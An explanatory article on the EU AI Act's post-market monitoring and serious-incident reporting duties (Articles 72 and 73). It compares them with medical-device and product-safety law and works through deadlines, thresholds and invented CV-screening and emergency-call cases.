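# Post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act

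## How product-safety law watches products after sale, and what the AI Act took from it

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and review data on how those systems perform in use, a duty known as post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the authorities. Both duties adapt rules that European law already applies to medical devices and consumer products.

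The annotated copy of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether paid or free. It defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer who buys the tool is the deployer. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both. The legal category "high-risk" includes the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and certain AI systems in products regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

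### Checks before sale and surveillance afterwards

EU product law works in two stages, before and after sale. Before sale, the manufacturer must show through a conformity assessment that the product meets the legal requirements. For riskier products, an independent testing or certification body, called a "notified body", takes part. The manufacturer then attaches the CE marking and may sell the product in every member state. No public authority approves most products first, so much depends on oversight after sale. Tests before sale also cover a limited number of users and situations, and some faults appear only once thousands of people use a product in ordinary conditions.

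After a product is sold, its manufacturer monitors it, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the manufacturer. Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 (EUR-Lex, 2024) gives the authorities their powers. They can demand technical documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises without warning, and buy samples under a cover identity to reverse-engineer them. An authority that finds a risk first orders the company to correct it within a set period. If the company fails to do so, the authority makes sure the product is restricted, banned, withdrawn (which stops further supply) or recalled (which brings it back from users). Except in urgent cases, companies get at least ten working days to put their case before any of these steps. The same regulation applies to AI systems under the AI Act.

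Authorities cannot test everything on the market, and they learn of many faults only when somebody reports them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published for consultation on 26 September 2025, lists an "early warning system" first among the aims of incident reporting. Reports should help authorities spot harmful patterns in high-risk systems early and order corrections in time.

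### Medical-device vigilance, step by step

The closest model for Articles 72 and 73 is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or a similar purpose, so the MDR already governs many AI products. This description follows the original 2017 text on EUR-Lex.

Article 83 requires the manufacturer of each device to run a surveillance system, proportionate to the device's risk class, that actively gathers and analyses data on quality, performance and safety throughout the device's lifetime. Article 84 requires the system to be based on a written surveillance plan, which for most devices is part of the technical documentation. The manufacturer must use the results to update its assessment of benefits and risks, its design information and its instructions for use, and must summarise them in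 reports. For devices in the two highest risk classes, IIb and III, it must update the report at least once a year. The report must include sales volume and an estimate of how many people use the device, which help readers judge how serious a given number of failures is.

Manufacturers must report serious incidents. Article 2(64) defines an incident broadly, as any malfunction or deterioration in a device's performance, including use errors caused by its ergonomics, as well as inadequate information from the manufacturer and undesirable side-effects. Under Article 2(65), an incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a temporary or permanent serious deterioration in someone's health, or a serious public health threat. The words "might have led" cover near misses. For example, if an infusion pump's software calculates a lethal dose and a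 nurse notices before starting the pump, the manufacturer must still report it, even though nobody was hurt.

Article 87 sets the time limits, which all run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident (general rule) | 15 days |
| Death, or unanticipated serious deterioration in a person's health | 10 days |
| Serious public health threat | 2 days |

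These deadlines are outer limits, and the general rule is that the manufacturer must report immediately once it has established that its device caused the incident or that a causal link is "reasonably possible". For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. A manufacturer that lacks the full facts may send an incomplete report and add the rest later, and one that is unsure whether an event is reportable must report it anyway. Article 87 of the MDR also requires member states to encourage patients, users and health professionals to report suspected serious incidents themselves. The authority passes these reports to the manufacturer, which must either file its own report or explain why it thinks none is due, and the authority can overrule the manufacturer.

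Reports of individual incidents can miss a problem that appears only as a pattern of minor ones, so Article 88 requires trend reporting. The manufacturer must report any statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the rise could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks. The manufacturer measures the rise against the rate it predicted in its own documentation, and its surveillance plan must set the statistical method and observation period in advance. For example, if a maker of glucose sensors expects two false readings per thousand uses and begins to see five, the rise can be reportable even if no false reading has harmed anyone.

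Once a serious incident is reported, Article 89 requires the manufacturer to assess the risk and look for the cause. The manufacturer must inform the authority before altering the device in a way that could spoil later evaluation. The authority makes its own assessment, monitors the manufacturer's investigation and can open an independent one. The usual remedy is a "field safety corrective action", which the manufacturer takes to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. The manufacturer tells users about it in a safety notice that is also open to the public, and files a final report with its findings when the investigation ends. Reports, trends and notices go into one EU-wide electronic system, which the Commission and the member states must search for patterns that point to new risks.

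Parts of this model may soon change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would give manufacturers 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents, according to *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The proposal is still before the legislators. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a Council of the EU progress report from the first half of 2026. If the change passes, the AI Act will still have the 15-day limit it copied from the MDR, while the MDR will allow 30 days for some incidents.

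### Accident reports and Safety Gate

The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988 (EUR-Lex, 2026), sets a simpler regime for consumer products. Article 20 requires a manufacturer to notify the authorities of the country concerned when its product causes an accident. The duty covers occurrences that "resulted in" a death or in serious adverse effects on a person's health and safety, so it excludes near misses. The manufacturer must act "without undue delay" once it knows of the accident, but there is no limit in days. Importers and distributors must tell the manufacturer about accidents they learn of, and online marketplaces have their own reporting duty.

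Under a separate duty, a manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must correct the problem and notify the authorities at once, even if nobody has been hurt. Consumer product-safety law therefore covers many near misses, but the company reports the hazard in the product rather than the event that revealed it.

Companies submit both kinds of notice through a web portal, the Safety Business Gateway. The portal is one of three parts of Safety Gate, according to *Regulation 2023/988/EU*, a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace-safety agency. The second is a public website where consumers can look up dangerous products and submit complaints. The third and oldest is the rapid alert system, formerly called RAPEX, through which authorities warn each other. When an authority or a company takes a corrective measure against a product that presents a serious risk, the national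 authorities have four working days to enter it in this system. The Commission then has four working days to check the entry and send it to the other member states, which report back on what they do about the product.

National authorities entered 4,671 alerts in the system in 2025 (European Commission, *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products*, 2026). That was 13% more than in 2024, more than double the number in 2022, and the most since the system started in 2003. Follow-up actions in other countries rose by 35% to 5,794. Cosmetics and toys made up over half of the cases (European Commission, *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025*, 2026). These figures count measures against products and don't show how many accidents happened. A rise can reflect closer checking as easily as less safe products.

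Article 73(11) of the AI Act connects AI incidents to this system. National authorities must notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it, "in accordance with Article 20 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020". Article 20 requires them to use RAPEX, and the General Product Safety Regulation now routes these notifications through Safety Gate. On paper, a report of a faulty recruitment tool therefore reaches the Commission through the same channel as an alert about a dangerous toy.

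However, Article 20 of Regulation 2019/1020 only loosely fits AI incidents, because it covers measures that authorities take. An authority bans or recalls a product that presents a serious risk, and it notifies the Commission because the effects reach beyond its own country. The notice describes the product's origin and supply chain, the risk, and the nature and duration of the measure. Under Article 73(11) of the AI Act, the incident alone triggers the notice, so there may be no measure to describe. The *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* does not resolve this. Its paragraph on national authorities repeats the statute, and its paragraph on the Commission's role is a single drafting note: "Inform/Establish other market authorities – Alert System".

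### From the 2021 proposal to Articles 72 and 73

The first draft of the Act already borrowed from product-safety law. In the Commission's proposal of April 2021, Article 61 covered post-market monitoring, and Article 62 covered the reporting of serious incidents and malfunctions, with a single limit of 15 days. The proposal's definition of a serious incident also included the MDR's wording on events that might have led, or might lead, to harm. During the negotiations, Parliament and Council removed that wording, brought infringements of fundamental-rights obligations into the definition itself, and added limits of ten and two days for more serious cases. The articles received their present numbers in the final text of 2024.

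Much of Article 73 copies the MDR, replacing "device" with "AI system". Its general 15-day rule has the same structure as the MDR's, with a duty to report immediately once a causal link is established or reasonably likely. The rules on reporting deaths, filing an incomplete first report and not altering evidence before informing the authorities follow the MDR almost word for word. The draft guidance's list of serious health harms is also "inspired by" a vigilance document for medical devices, according to a footnote.

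Article 73 omits the MDR's trend reporting and its requirement to report when in doubt. It also covers harms that medical vigilance never had to deal with, some of which are harder to detect. A patient with a burn, or the doctor who treats it, can usually tell that something went wrong and which device was in use. If a ranking tool rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity, she sees only the rejection, and neither she nor the employer may have any reason to suspect the software.

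### Who is covered, and from when

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), which changed the scope and timetable of the high-risk rules. A system in one of the Annex III areas is still high-risk unless its provider documents, under Article 6(3), that it poses no significant risk of harm. Under Annex I, an AI system is high-risk if it is a listed product or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude functions that serve only convenience or performance. It also moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, which includes cars and aircraft and where Articles 72 and 73 do not apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028.

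Technical standards and the national authorities that were to supervise the rules were late, so the Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties for high-risk systems. These sections were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new start date is 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, while Annex I systems have until 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Articles 72 and 73, so both articles have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they cover only "high-risk AI systems", and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part.

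On the more convincing reading, the monitoring and reporting duties have no practical effect until December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the Chapter III date "only if" the design changes significantly from that date onwards. That limit covers the whole Act, including Articles 72 and 73. The Commission's guidance on the monitoring plan is also not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the new dates. These parts of the Omnibus make it hard to argue that legislators meant to delay only the three sections they named, and that Annex III is clear enough for providers to know whether their systems are high-risk.

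According to Recital 39 of the Omnibus, Article 111(2) depends on the date when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, so later units of the same design may still be sold without additional obligations. A provider that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it to private employers for years without having to report serious incidents under Article 73, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

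## The monitoring system and the monitoring plan

The monitoring system that Article 72 requires consists of procedures and staff as well as software. The provider must document it and keep it running throughout the AI system's lifetime. The monitoring system is based on a written plan that sets out what the provider will measure and how it will respond to the results.

### What goes in and what comes out

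The AI Act Service Desk's consolidated text of *Article 72* requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse performance data, so the provider cannot simply wait for complaints. The data may come from deployers or other sources. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft quality management standard from the European standards bodies, lists logs, end users, complaints, regulators and serious incidents as data sources. It also calls for feedback from the people a system affects, including those who never use it, such as rejected job applicants.

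The provider uses this data to check whether the system still meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which it had to meet before sale. These cover risk management, training data, documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A system can therefore stay accurate and still have a compliance problem. For example, if recruiters have begun to accept every recommendation without reading the CVs, the design may no longer support real human oversight.

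If the provider has reason to think that the system does not comply, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to inform distributors and deployers. Under Article 9(2)(c), the provider must also use the monitoring data to look for new risks and update its risk management. If the data reveal a serious incident, the provider must report it under Article 73.

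Monitoring must be proportionate to the nature of the technology and the risks of the system. A model that keeps learning after sale needs closer attention than a fixed set of rules. Article 72 does not mention company size. However, under Article 17 on quality management, which the Digital Omnibus reworded, smaller firms may organise their procedures more simply but must keep the rigour that compliance requires.

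"Where relevant", the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. For example, a CV-screening tool may receive applicants from a job site whose algorithm decides who sees an advertisement. If that algorithm starts showing engineering jobs mostly to men, the screening tool's results will change even though nobody has modified it.

Article 72 excludes the "sensitive operational data" of police and other law-enforcement deployers, meaning data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The exclusion protects investigations, but the provider of a face-recognition system may therefore never see the case files that show which matches were wrong.

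### The plan and its template

The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation described in Annex IV, which the provider must complete before sale and keep up to date. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for this documentation. Authorities can demand to see the documentation, but for most Annex III systems the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to read the plan before the system reaches the market.

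The original Act would have made the plans fairly uniform by requiring the Commission to adopt a binding template, with a list of elements every plan must include, by 2 February 2026. In July 2026, nearly six months after that deadline, the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to adopt a binding template. The Commission must now publish guidance "including a template" by 2 September 2027.

Recital 41 of the Omnibus calls the new template voluntary and explains the change. Legislators wanted binding uniform rules only where strictly necessary, and thought that providers should be able to fit monitoring to their own organisation. This reasoning has some merit, since makers of exam-grading software and border-control systems need to watch for different things. However, authorities will receive plans in many formats and will find it harder to compare them. A binding template might not have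 solved the harder problem, because a list of headings would still have left providers to choose their own thresholds.

The timing is also awkward, because a provider launching an Annex III system in December 2027 will have only three months to turn the guidance into a plan, while makers of Annex I products will have eleven.

### Adding AI to an existing plan

Many makers of regulated products already run a monitoring system, such as the one the MDR requires for medical devices. Article 72(4) lets them add the AI elements to it instead of building a second one, as long as it provides an equivalent level of protection. A device maker would typically have to add checks for problems specific to AI, such as bias or unpredictable model behaviour.

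Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance have the same option, but only for systems under point 5 of Annex III, which includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A bank can therefore build the monitoring of its own credit-scoring system into its existing controls, but not the monitoring of a recruitment tool, which falls under point 4. A software firm that sells credit-scoring systems to banks does not qualify because it is not a financial institution.

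The Omnibus left in place the wording of Article 72(4), which says that providers integrate the elements "using the template". Read literally, this requires a device maker that chooses integration to use a template that is optional for a recruitment-software firm. Recital 41 suggests that legislators did not intend this, and the Commission's guidance could settle the point.

Another new provision, Article 2(13), lets the Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to Annex I products if those products' own safety laws protect people at least as well. Article 72 is not on that list, so the monitoring duty would stay, but a provider would have fewer requirements to monitor against.

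### Practical material in the meantime

Spain's AI agency developed a non-binding guide to monitoring from a trial with companies and last revised it in December 2025, before the Omnibus. AESIA (2025) first distinguishes data from indicators. A blood-sugar reading of 115 mg/dL is data. It becomes an indicator once the provider has set a normal range, 70 to 99 in the guide's example, and decided what a reading outside that range means. The documentation should give each indicator's data source, normal range and any related risk. For each monitoring task, it should give the purpose, the frequency, the person responsible and how results are recorded.

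Some indicators can trigger an alarm within minutes. In one of the guide's examples, a smart insulin pump that normally makes about 45 predictions a minute suddenly makes 3,640. Other indicators take far longer to measure, such as whether a staff-promotion tool chose the right people. It is even harder to know whether the tool was right to pass someone over. AESIA suggests using a control group, in which the personnel department assesses some employees by hand and the provider compares those decisions with the ones the tool would have made. The control group also provides independent data for retraining, because a tool retrained on promotions it recommended will increasingly reinforce its initial preferences.

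The guide also warns against relying on a threshold alone. If accuracy falls from 99.8% to 99.6% and then 99.2%, an alarm set at 98% will not go off, even though accuracy is clearly declining. The guide is weak on discrimination. Its main example is a promotion tool biased by ethnicity and sex, but none of the tables of sample indicators compares outcomes between groups of people. They cover things like error rates, processor load and failed logins. AESIA tells providers to extend the tables to fit their own risk assessment, and anyone selling a recruitment tool would have to do so.

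The other main source is the European standard on quality management. The final version, EN 18286:2026, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17, which requires a quality management system that includes post-market monitoring. The Commission announced on 19 October that the EU's Official Journal had listed the standard, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Authorities presume that a company following a listed standard meets the legal requirements covered by that standard.

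Under the October 2025 draft, which may differ from the final text, providers were to define in advance what counts as a breach of their quality objectives. A breach could be a single event, a number of events within a set period, or a gradual shift in performance. Providers could also set a range of acceptable deviation.

### An invented example: screening CVs

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a CV-screening tool to 40 employers. The tool runs on the company's servers and shortlists applicants for interview. In tests before sale, it shortlisted 24% of women and 25% of men. Under the monitoring plan, staff divide the women's rate by the men's every month. They investigate if the ratio is below 0.80 and the gap is so large that chance alone would produce it in fewer than one month out of twenty. The Act prescribes neither threshold.

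| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before sale | 480 of 2,000 (24%) | 500 of 2,000 (25%) | 0.96 |
| March, all employers | 391 of 1,700 (23%) | 525 of 2,100 (25%) | 0.92 |
| April, all employers | 342 of 1,800 (19%) | 550 of 2,200 (25%) | 0.76 |
| April, one small employer | 4 of 20 (20%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0.67 |

In April the ratio for all employers is 0.19 ÷ 0.25 = 0.76, which is below the threshold. To check whether chance could explain the gap, staff calculate the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by luck if the tool treated both sexes alike. The tool shortlisted 22.3% of all applicants in April, so the standard error is √(0.223 × 0.777 × (1/1,800 + 1/2,200)), or about 1.3 percentage points. The actual gap of 6 points is 4.5 times as large, and luck alone would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 months.

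The alert goes to a named engineer, who first checks the mix of jobs. If many women applied in April to employers that shortlist few people of either sex, the overall rate for women would fall without any employer treating them worse. The engineer rules this out by comparing rates within each employer, then finds that an update at the end of March made the tool mark down candidates with career breaks, which are more common among the women in the pool. The company restores the old version, scores April's applications again, tells employers which candidates to reconsider, and adds career breaks to its risk file. It must also decide whether it has a serious incident to report.

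The small employer's ratio is even lower, at 0.67, but it means very little because one more woman on the shortlist would have raised it to 0.83. With 20 women and 20 men, a tool that gave every applicant the same 25% chance would still produce a ratio below 0.80 in about one month out of three. The plan's second condition filters out most of these false alarms, but it also makes real discrimination at a small employer very hard to detect, because random variation hides a true gap of 6 points. The company can combine several months of data, but then it learns of a problem later. If it combines data from several employers instead, the average may hide a fault that affects only one of them.

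### Data in the deployer's hands

Monitoring is easy for the invented company because the tool runs on its own servers. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, when the Act was still a proposal, that providers often do not operate the systems they sell, and that contracts may leave the logs with the user or a third party. Even a provider with full logs knows whom the tool shortlisted but not who got the job or how well they did in it, which is information the employer holds.

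The final Act only partly closes this gap. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to its instructions, to inform the provider "where relevant", and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. It does not require them to send performance data regularly. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement on information and technical access between a provider and the companies that supply it with models or components, though it exempts most free and open-source components. The Act requires no equivalent agreement with customers, so the provider has to negotiate access in its sales contracts, and a small vendor may have little bargaining power against a large employer.

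If a provider cannot detect faults without the deployer, CEN-CENELEC's draft requires it to include in the instructions for use any monitoring requirements necessary to reduce risk. Deployers are legally required to follow those instructions.

Checks for ethnic bias face a further obstacle because ethnicity is among the "special categories" of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process such data where strictly necessary to detect bias, but forbids them to pass it to other parties. An employer relying on Article 4a could apparently calculate shortlisting rates by ethnicity and send the provider anonymous totals, but not the individual records the provider would need to trace the cause of any disparity. Article 4a does not require the employer to run this check.

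### When an update makes a new product

Monitoring compares a system with its past, which assumes it is still the same system. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, illustrates the difficulty with software that a hospital uses to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. Twelve institutions hold licences for the software. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the software explains its results. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

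Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with Section 2 or alters the intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If the hospital's engineers made the change, the hospital becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes over the monitoring duty. The original provider must normally share documentation and known failure modes with the hospital.

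Ferrario proposes a more explicit test. A system remains the same if it keeps its function, its documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, and its overall level of performance against those commitments. By this test, the hospital's software has probably become a new system, unless the provider had documented the changes in advance. The test also covers whether copies in use at the same time are the same system, a question for which Ferrario finds no criterion in the Act. If one hospital has altered its copy, monitoring data from the other eleven may be of little use in assessing it.

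Requiring the same level of performance seems too strict for monitoring, however. A system would count as new if its overall performance dropped, whereas under the Act it is the same product, now possibly in breach, and the provider is expected to fix it. The draft standard is more practical, requiring providers to be able to identify each version and trace it to the customers who received it. For changes planned in advance, providers can document test methods, numerical limits and the cumulative effect of all the changes, because a series of small updates can add up to a large one. In the CV example, recording the version behind each decision lets the engineer link April's gap to the March update.

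Ferrario also recommends standardised reporting, so that authorities can compare systems over time and between deployments. The Omnibus moved in the opposite direction by making the template voluntary.

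## What must be reported, to whom and how fast

Article 73 covers only "serious incidents". Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

- (a) death, or serious harm to someone's health
- (b) a disruption to the running or management of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- (c) an infringement of EU rules meant to protect fundamental rights
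- (d) serious damage to property or the environment

The Act does not define "incident". In the *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, the Commission loosely describes it as an unplanned deviation in performance. A malfunction is a failure to work as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the technical documentation. Misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime all qualify. This threshold is low, so the duty to report depends mainly on the harm and its cause.

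### Cause

Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. The causal link can include a human decision. For example, a recruitment system may discard qualified candidates because of their ethnicity, and the employer then considers only those who passed.

The Commission's draft test compares what happened with what would have happened if the system had worked properly. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), instead compares it with what would have happened without the system. The two tests give different results if, for instance, software gives low priority to an emergency call that a human dispatcher would also have misjudged. The patient would have been no better off without the software, but would have been better off if it had ranked the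 call correctly, so only the Commission's test treats the error as a cause. The Act itself is unclear, because Article 73(2) refers to a causal link between the "AI system" and the serious incident.

The Commission excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, but includes harm from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Trusting a ranking without checking it, as a dispatcher might, would probably count as foreseeable misuse.

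### How serious the harm must be

The draft sets a fairly low threshold for harm to health, covering temporary impairment of a body function, psychological illness that interferes with daily life, and any condition that requires a hospital stay.

A disruption of critical infrastructure, meaning the assets and systems needed to provide an essential service, must be both serious and irreversible to qualify. The Commission reads "serious" broadly enough to include "disruption in social and economic activities", so the irreversibility condition excludes far more cases. Its signs of irreversibility include contaminated water, records that nobody can reliably restore, and equipment that takes years to replace. A blackout that ends after ten hours would not normally qualify, although a death during the blackout could.

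Damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose. The draft also requires the cost of the damage to exceed 5% of the purchase price, but exceeding that minimum is not enough on its own. Purchase price is an odd measure, since the minimum for a house bought for €50,000 forty years ago would be only €2,500.

The draft sets no figure for environmental harm. It refers providers to the EU's Environmental Crime Directive, whose criteria include the original condition of the environment and how extensive, lasting and reversible the damage is.

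### Does one infringement of rights count?

Unlike points (a), (b) and (d) of the definition, point (c) does not contain the word "serious". The Commission nevertheless proposes that providers report infringements under point (c) only if they "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale", referring to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, and a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

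One of the Commission's two reasons is that Article 73 applies only to serious incidents. This is circular, because Article 3(49) determines which incidents are serious, and its point (c) includes infringements without further condition. A footnote in the draft quotes the OECD's definition of a serious AI incident, which has almost the same list of harms but specifies "a serious violation of human rights". The EU's legislators could also have put the word "serious" in point (c).

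The other, practical reason is that without a filter, authorities could receive many reports that require no action. This is a fair concern when one system makes thousands of decisions a day. But the narrow reading requires a provider to establish the scale of a problem before reporting it, which fits poorly with the aim of early warning. Software tends to apply the same rule to everyone, so one confirmed case of discrimination may be the first sign of many more.

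The draft is also hard to reconcile with one of its own examples. To illustrate indirect causation, the Commission describes a credit-scoring system that wrongly rates one person as unreliable, which leads to the person being refused a loan. Of the four harms, only point (c) could plausibly cover this, and only if the refusal breached an obligation such as a ban on discrimination. The example concerns causation, so it doesn't prove that the Commission considers a single refusal reportable, but it leaves providers with conflicting signals. The wording of the Act, which guidance cannot change, favours the broader reading.

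If marking down career breaks amounted to unlawful indirect discrimination, the invented CV-screening company from the previous section would probably have to report under either reading. Its tool shortlisted 342 women in April, but would have shortlisted 432 at the 24% rate measured before sale. If the fault had affected only the small employer with 20 female applicants, the company would have to report under the Act's wording but probably not under the draft.

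### The time limits

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious incident (general rule) | 15 days after awareness |
| Death of a person | 10 days after awareness |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after awareness |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days after awareness |

The numbers of days match those in the MDR, but the MDR's ten-day limit also covers some serious injuries, for which the AI Act allows 15 days.

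Under Article 3(61), a "widespread infringement" is an unlawful act or omission that harms, or is likely to harm, the "collective interests of individuals". It must either affect people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the responsible company is based, or be the same kind of infringement committed by the same operator in at least three member states at once. The Commission says the event must also be a serious incident, so likely future harm is not enough.

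If its customers were spread over three countries, the CV company might therefore have to report the April fault within two days instead of 15. The draft leaves some doubt, because its examples of collective interests are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. But it defines collective interests as those shared by a group of people, which could include equal treatment in recruitment.

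### When the clock starts

These deadlines are outer limits, as in the MDR. A provider must report as soon as it finds a likely causal link between the AI system and the incident or, in the case of a death, as soon as it suspects such a link. It may send an incomplete report first.

The latest date for reporting depends on when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the serious incident. This could mean that the provider's time limit starts when the deployer becomes aware, or that the deployer's awareness matters only if the deployer has to report in the provider's place. The second reading seems fairer, because under the first a provider could miss a two-day deadline before hearing of the incident. A cautious provider would still count from the date when either of them first became aware.

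It is also unclear what counts as awareness. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists this among the points it explains but only repeats the statutory wording. The accompanying reporting form, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), has separate fields for the date of detection and the "Manufacturer awareness date of reportability". The second field suggests that the reporting period starts only when the provider realises that it has to report. If so, a provider could delay its deadline by investigating slowly.

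### From the deployer to the Commission

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. In its draft guidance, the Commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the deployer cannot reach the provider, the deployer takes on the provider's obligations. Under the draft, a provider that has not answered within 24 hours counts as unreachable. A deployer such as an employer could then have to investigate software whose inner workings it cannot see.

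The provider reports to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred. Under the draft, a provider that does not know the location uses the deployer's place of business. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.

The provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The Commission's draft extends this to any change that could hinder the authority's assessment, including software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs. The CV company restored an old version of its tool as soon as it found the fault. Under the draft, it should have told the authority first, and it would be wise to keep a copy of the faulty version. The rule requires notice, not permission, so it need not delay an urgent repair for long.

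The authority must take "appropriate measures" within seven days of receiving the notification, under Article 19 of Regulation 2019/1020, which covers products that present a serious risk. Companies normally get ten working days to respond before an authority acts, so an authority that orders a recall within the seven days would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases. It may also have only an incomplete first report to work from.

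If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the national bodies that protect those rights, such as equality bodies. Under the amended Article 77, these bodies can obtain the documents they need through that authority. The national authorities also report the incident to the Commission under Article 73(11).

### When the AI Office receives the report

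The Digital Omnibus replaced this route for some high-risk systems. Under the new Article 75(1a), a provider reports to the AI Office if that office supervises its system. This applies when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose AI model behind it, or when the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

A large AI company that sells a recruitment tool based on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office, while a start-up that licenses the same model for a rival tool reports to the national authority. As exceptions to the rule on general-purpose models, national authorities remain responsible for AI systems in Annex I products, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

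The time limits are the same, but the AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred. Article 75(1a) also does not apply Article 73(11), so the product-safety alert system is not used. Authorities in the country where the harm occurred may still learn of the incident from the deployer, since most deployers remain under national supervision.

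### Fines for not reporting

Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies), for breaches of the provisions it lists. The list includes deployers' duties under Article 26 and providers' general duties under Article 16, but not Article 73. A deployer that fails to tell the provider about a death therefore risks this fine. If a provider fails to tell the authority, the penalty depends on national law. Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for any infringement of the Act, but the amounts may differ between countries.

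A national authority may still be able to impose the larger fine indirectly, through Article 16. That article requires providers to have a quality management system, which must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. It also requires them to comply with Article 20, which obliges them to inform authorities when they learn that a system presents a risk. A provider that has no reporting procedure or conceals a dangerous fault could breach these duties.

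The AI Office does not need this indirect route, because Article 75c(4), which the Omnibus added, lets it impose the fines in Article 99(4) for any infringement, "including those not listed in Article 99(4)". If the two recruitment-tool companies above both conceal the same kind of incident, the one that owns its model clearly faces the EU maximum, while the start-up's possible fine depends mainly on where the incident occurred.

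### An invented example: an emergency call

In a hypothetical case set in 2029, an ambulance service uses software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, a high-risk use under Annex III. The software is not a medical device, no other reporting law applies, and the provider did not build it on its own general-purpose model.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A man calls with chest pain. The software ranks the call as low priority, the ambulance takes 50 minutes, and he dies. |
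| 3 | The ambulance service reviews the call and suspects the ranking. That evening it informs the provider and the authority. |
| 4 | The provider reads the message and finds that the software misheard the word "chest". It suspects a causal link and files an incomplete first report the same day. |
| 5 | The provider saves the faulty version and the logs, tells the authority that it will restore an earlier version, and does so. |
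| 11 | The authority's seven days end. It has ordered the provider to make the same change for its other customers. |
| 40 | The provider files its final report. |

Because the incident involved a death, the provider had to make its first report as soon as it suspected a link. The latest date for that report was day 14, or day 13 if the period began when the ambulance service became aware. Article 73 sets no deadline for the final report.

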